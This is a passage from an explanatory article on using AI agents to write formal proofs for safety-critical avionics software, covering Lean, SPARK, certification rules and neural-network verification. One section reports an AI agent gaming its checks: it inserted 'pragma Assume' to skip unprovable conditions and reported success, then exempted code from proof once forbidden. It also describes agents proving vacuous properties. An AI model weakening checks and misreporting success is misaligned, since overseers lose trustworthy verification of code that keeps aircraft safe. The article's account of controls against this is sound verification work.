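The other fault was in the agent's code for an encryption method called FrodoKEM. The code packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and so did the tests of the smallest version. Tests of the larger versions against published values revealed the mistake. These tests had an advantage over the proofs because their expected answers came from somewhere other than the agent.

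Most of Philipp's modules are proved only to be free of run-time errors, which was also Altran's default before AI. He proved functional correctness mainly for building blocks, such as the AES cipher, whose mathematics was simple enough to specify. Reducing the labour of proof was therefore not enough by itself to extend most of the proofs to functional correctness.

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

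In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Finding a proof may take days of search and some luck, but the check doesn't depend on how the author found it or whether the author is honest. If an AI invents a step, the kernel rejects the proof. A company can therefore accept proofs from a model that it doesn't trust or understand.

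An untrustworthy author can still change what is to be proved. Philipp's agent did this when it could not prove some conditions about an encryption method. It inserted SPARK's `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and reported success. One such line would rescue the limiter with the mistyped test:

```
pragma Assume (X /= 11);
if X > 11 then Y := 10; else Y := X; end if;
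```

The proof now succeeds because the prover ignores the one input that triggers the bug. After Philipp forbade the agent to use the command this way, it began to mark sections of code as outside SPARK, which exempts them from proof. He could not ban that automatically because some code, such as code for network connections, has to stay outside SPARK, so a person had to check each case.

Serbanuta and colleagues had stricter controls. Their agents could fill in only the proof, and the theorem statement had to stay identical, byte for byte. Lean also had to report that the proof used no assumptions beyond its three standard axioms. Even with these controls, a reader still has to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it, the theorem statement and the translation from Rust to Lean. The researchers tested the translation by running 19,555 cases in both versions, and all the results agreed,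 which is good evidence that the translator is correct but not a proof.

Users of SPARK, Dafny and Verus have to trust more, because the automatic provers normally return only a verdict. As with Caveat, a mistake in the prover could let a faulty function pass verification.

DO-178 requires a company to qualify a tool only if nobody verifies the tool's output, so a company could leave the AI unqualified and qualify the proof checker, which is much smaller and behaves the same way every time. That would not work if AI also replaced the person who compares the specification with the requirement. An expert who audited the automatic reviewer that Wang and Sun used agreed with 97 per cent of its decisions, but found that it had accepted four contracts that contradicted the requirements.

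### Object code, timing and approval

Philipp's proofs cover the source code, but he compiled it with an ordinary compiler, which could introduce errors. AI does not remove that risk, but it could make verified compilers easier to produce. The theorem about a compiler is short compared with its proof, it applies to every program, and experts can agree on it once. In those respects it is more like the Riemann hypothesis than a flight-control requirement. Someone would still have to describe the programming language and the processor correctly.

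Timing remains a separate problem. Breen and colleagues translated 127 of their verified Dafny programs into Python and ran the original competition tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 gave no wrong answers, but used too much time or memory. This was partly because some of Dafny's data types translate into slow Python code. The AI had also chosen slow algorithms that were easier to prove correct, since the specifications didn't require speed. An avionics company would still need tools like aiT to calculate how long each task could take.

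AI can help prepare the documents used to persuade the authority. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Xcert AI, a system that helps engineers work through certification requirements, was a finalist in a competition held by EASA, the European aviation authority. But an official still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

DO-333 sets conditions for the method but none for the author, so it doesn't seem to exclude a proof because an AI wrote it. However, there appears to be no public case of an authority giving credit for an AI-written proof. Changing the rules would also be slow. The committee that produced DO-178C and DO-333 took more than six years, whereas AI has gone from solving about two-thirds of DafnyBench to more than nine-tenths in two years.

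### The case for wide adoption

Bursuc and colleagues, who include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, argue that formal verification has stayed niche because it takes much more human labour than programming, and they expect AI to remove most of that labour. They imagine compilers that verify programs as a final step, and a future in which people write only specifications. In *Correctness In An Agentic World*, the programmer Antoine Grondin (2026) expects AI agents to write most code and thinks that formal methods, once exotic, must now become standard practice because the costs have shifted in their favour.

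Philipp offers one of the few comparisons with human work. A junior SPARK developer took about six weeks to write a version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents, a fortieth of the time. He estimates the figure at about a twentieth if he includes reviewing the work and preparing the agents' instructions. He calls the comparison illustrative, and it involves only one developer and one program. Even a much smaller saving would weaken the old objections that proof needs scarce specialists and takes too long.

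AI would probably save less work at Airbus. By 2016, its tools automatically proved 98 per cent of the conditions in the sample that Correnson and Souyris reported. AI could supply loop invariants, finish the remaining proofs and repair them after a change, but Airbus's engineers would still have to write the contracts and check that they were complete. A company that starts with informal requirements and no proof experts has more to gain from AI, but it has more specification work to do first.

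AI makes testing easier as well as proof, so proof still has to compete with testing. In *agentic testing*, Dan Luu compared the two in September 2026 by having GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust program for Zstd, a data compression format. He told the agents to use various tools, such as Verus, Lean or fuzzing (testing with random inputs), and ran each instruction 160 times. Hidden tests then checked the results.

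No technique did much better than the others, and agents with no instructions about testing scored above average. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, and how the agents used the tools is more informative. Agents that had to use formal tools mostly proved properties that had little to do with the likely bugs. In one Verus proof, the agent assumed three facts and then proved the same three in a different order.

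A calculation in Zstd shows how little such proofs could achieve. The program has to add 32,512 to a two-byte number. Many agents combined the numbers with a bitwise "or", which equals the sum only when the two numbers have no binary 1s in the same place. If the two-byte number is 256, the sum is 32,768 but the "or" gives 32,512. Some agents proved properties related to this calculation with a prover, then wrote the wrong code anyway.

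Luu's agents had to choose what to prove. An avionics team would not have to leave that choice to AI, because its low-level requirements describe what each function should do. The detailed requirements that make avionics software expensive could therefore also make it better suited to AI-written proofs than most other software. But the requirements help only if someone turns them into complete contracts and a person who did not rely on the AI checks those contracts.

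### Learned components on aircraft

Neural networks present a different problem, because they learn their behaviour from examples. An engineer can write a contract for the code that runs a network and prove that the code does the arithmetic correctly, but that doesn't show that the network gives good advice. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, so no low-level requirement explains why one of them is 0.37. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because a common type of artificial neuron has only one decision, whether its total is above zero, and a few tests could make every such decision come out both ways.

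EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviacion al Dia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that they cover systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. According to Ryan, a June 2026 concept paper extended EASA's work to Level 3, advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

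EASA wants evidence about the conditions in which the system will operate and the data it learned from, instead of a chain from requirements to lines of code. In a 2026 paper for aviation regulators, EASA lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and checks that the data represent real conditions. It also wants robustness tests and performance monitoring. A developer would have to declare the conditions in which the system is meant to work and show that it performs safely in them.

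The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that finish learning before installation from those that continue to learn in service. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards where possible.

The main standard in preparation comes from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. Their presentation at an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes it as guidance for aeronautical systems that use machine learning and gives June 2026 as the planned publication date. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for supporting information and for a report on the gaps concerning reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

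Researchers can prove some properties of small networks. Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 10, and two neurons:

```
a = max(0, x - 4);
b = max(0, x - 6);
y = a - b;
```

Suppose y must never exceed 2. Interval analysis bounds a between 0 and 6 and b between 0 and 4, which shows only that y is between −4 and 6. A more precise method splits the inputs into cases by whether each neuron is "on", meaning its total is above zero. If x is at most 4, both are off and y is 0. If x is between 4 and 6, only a is on, and y is x − 4, which is at most 2. If x is above 6, both are on and y is 2. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

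Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a method that avoids splitting most neurons into separate cases. They applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, for an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For most of these networks they proved, for example, that the network does not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead within certain distances and approaching. They also found an input for which one network broke another expected property.

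This worked because the inputs were a few physical quantities, such as distance, angle and speed, so engineers could write down what "directly ahead and approaching" meant. Nobody can define a runway in terms of the pixels in a camera image. For image networks, researchers usually prove that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. Such a proof covers only pictures close to the original, and the answer for the original may be wrong.

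Another option is to leave the network unproved and put a simple, provable program, such as the limiter, between it and the aircraft. The limiter's output never exceeds 10, whatever command the network sends, and the proof needs no assumptions about training or data. A real version would also need a lower bound.
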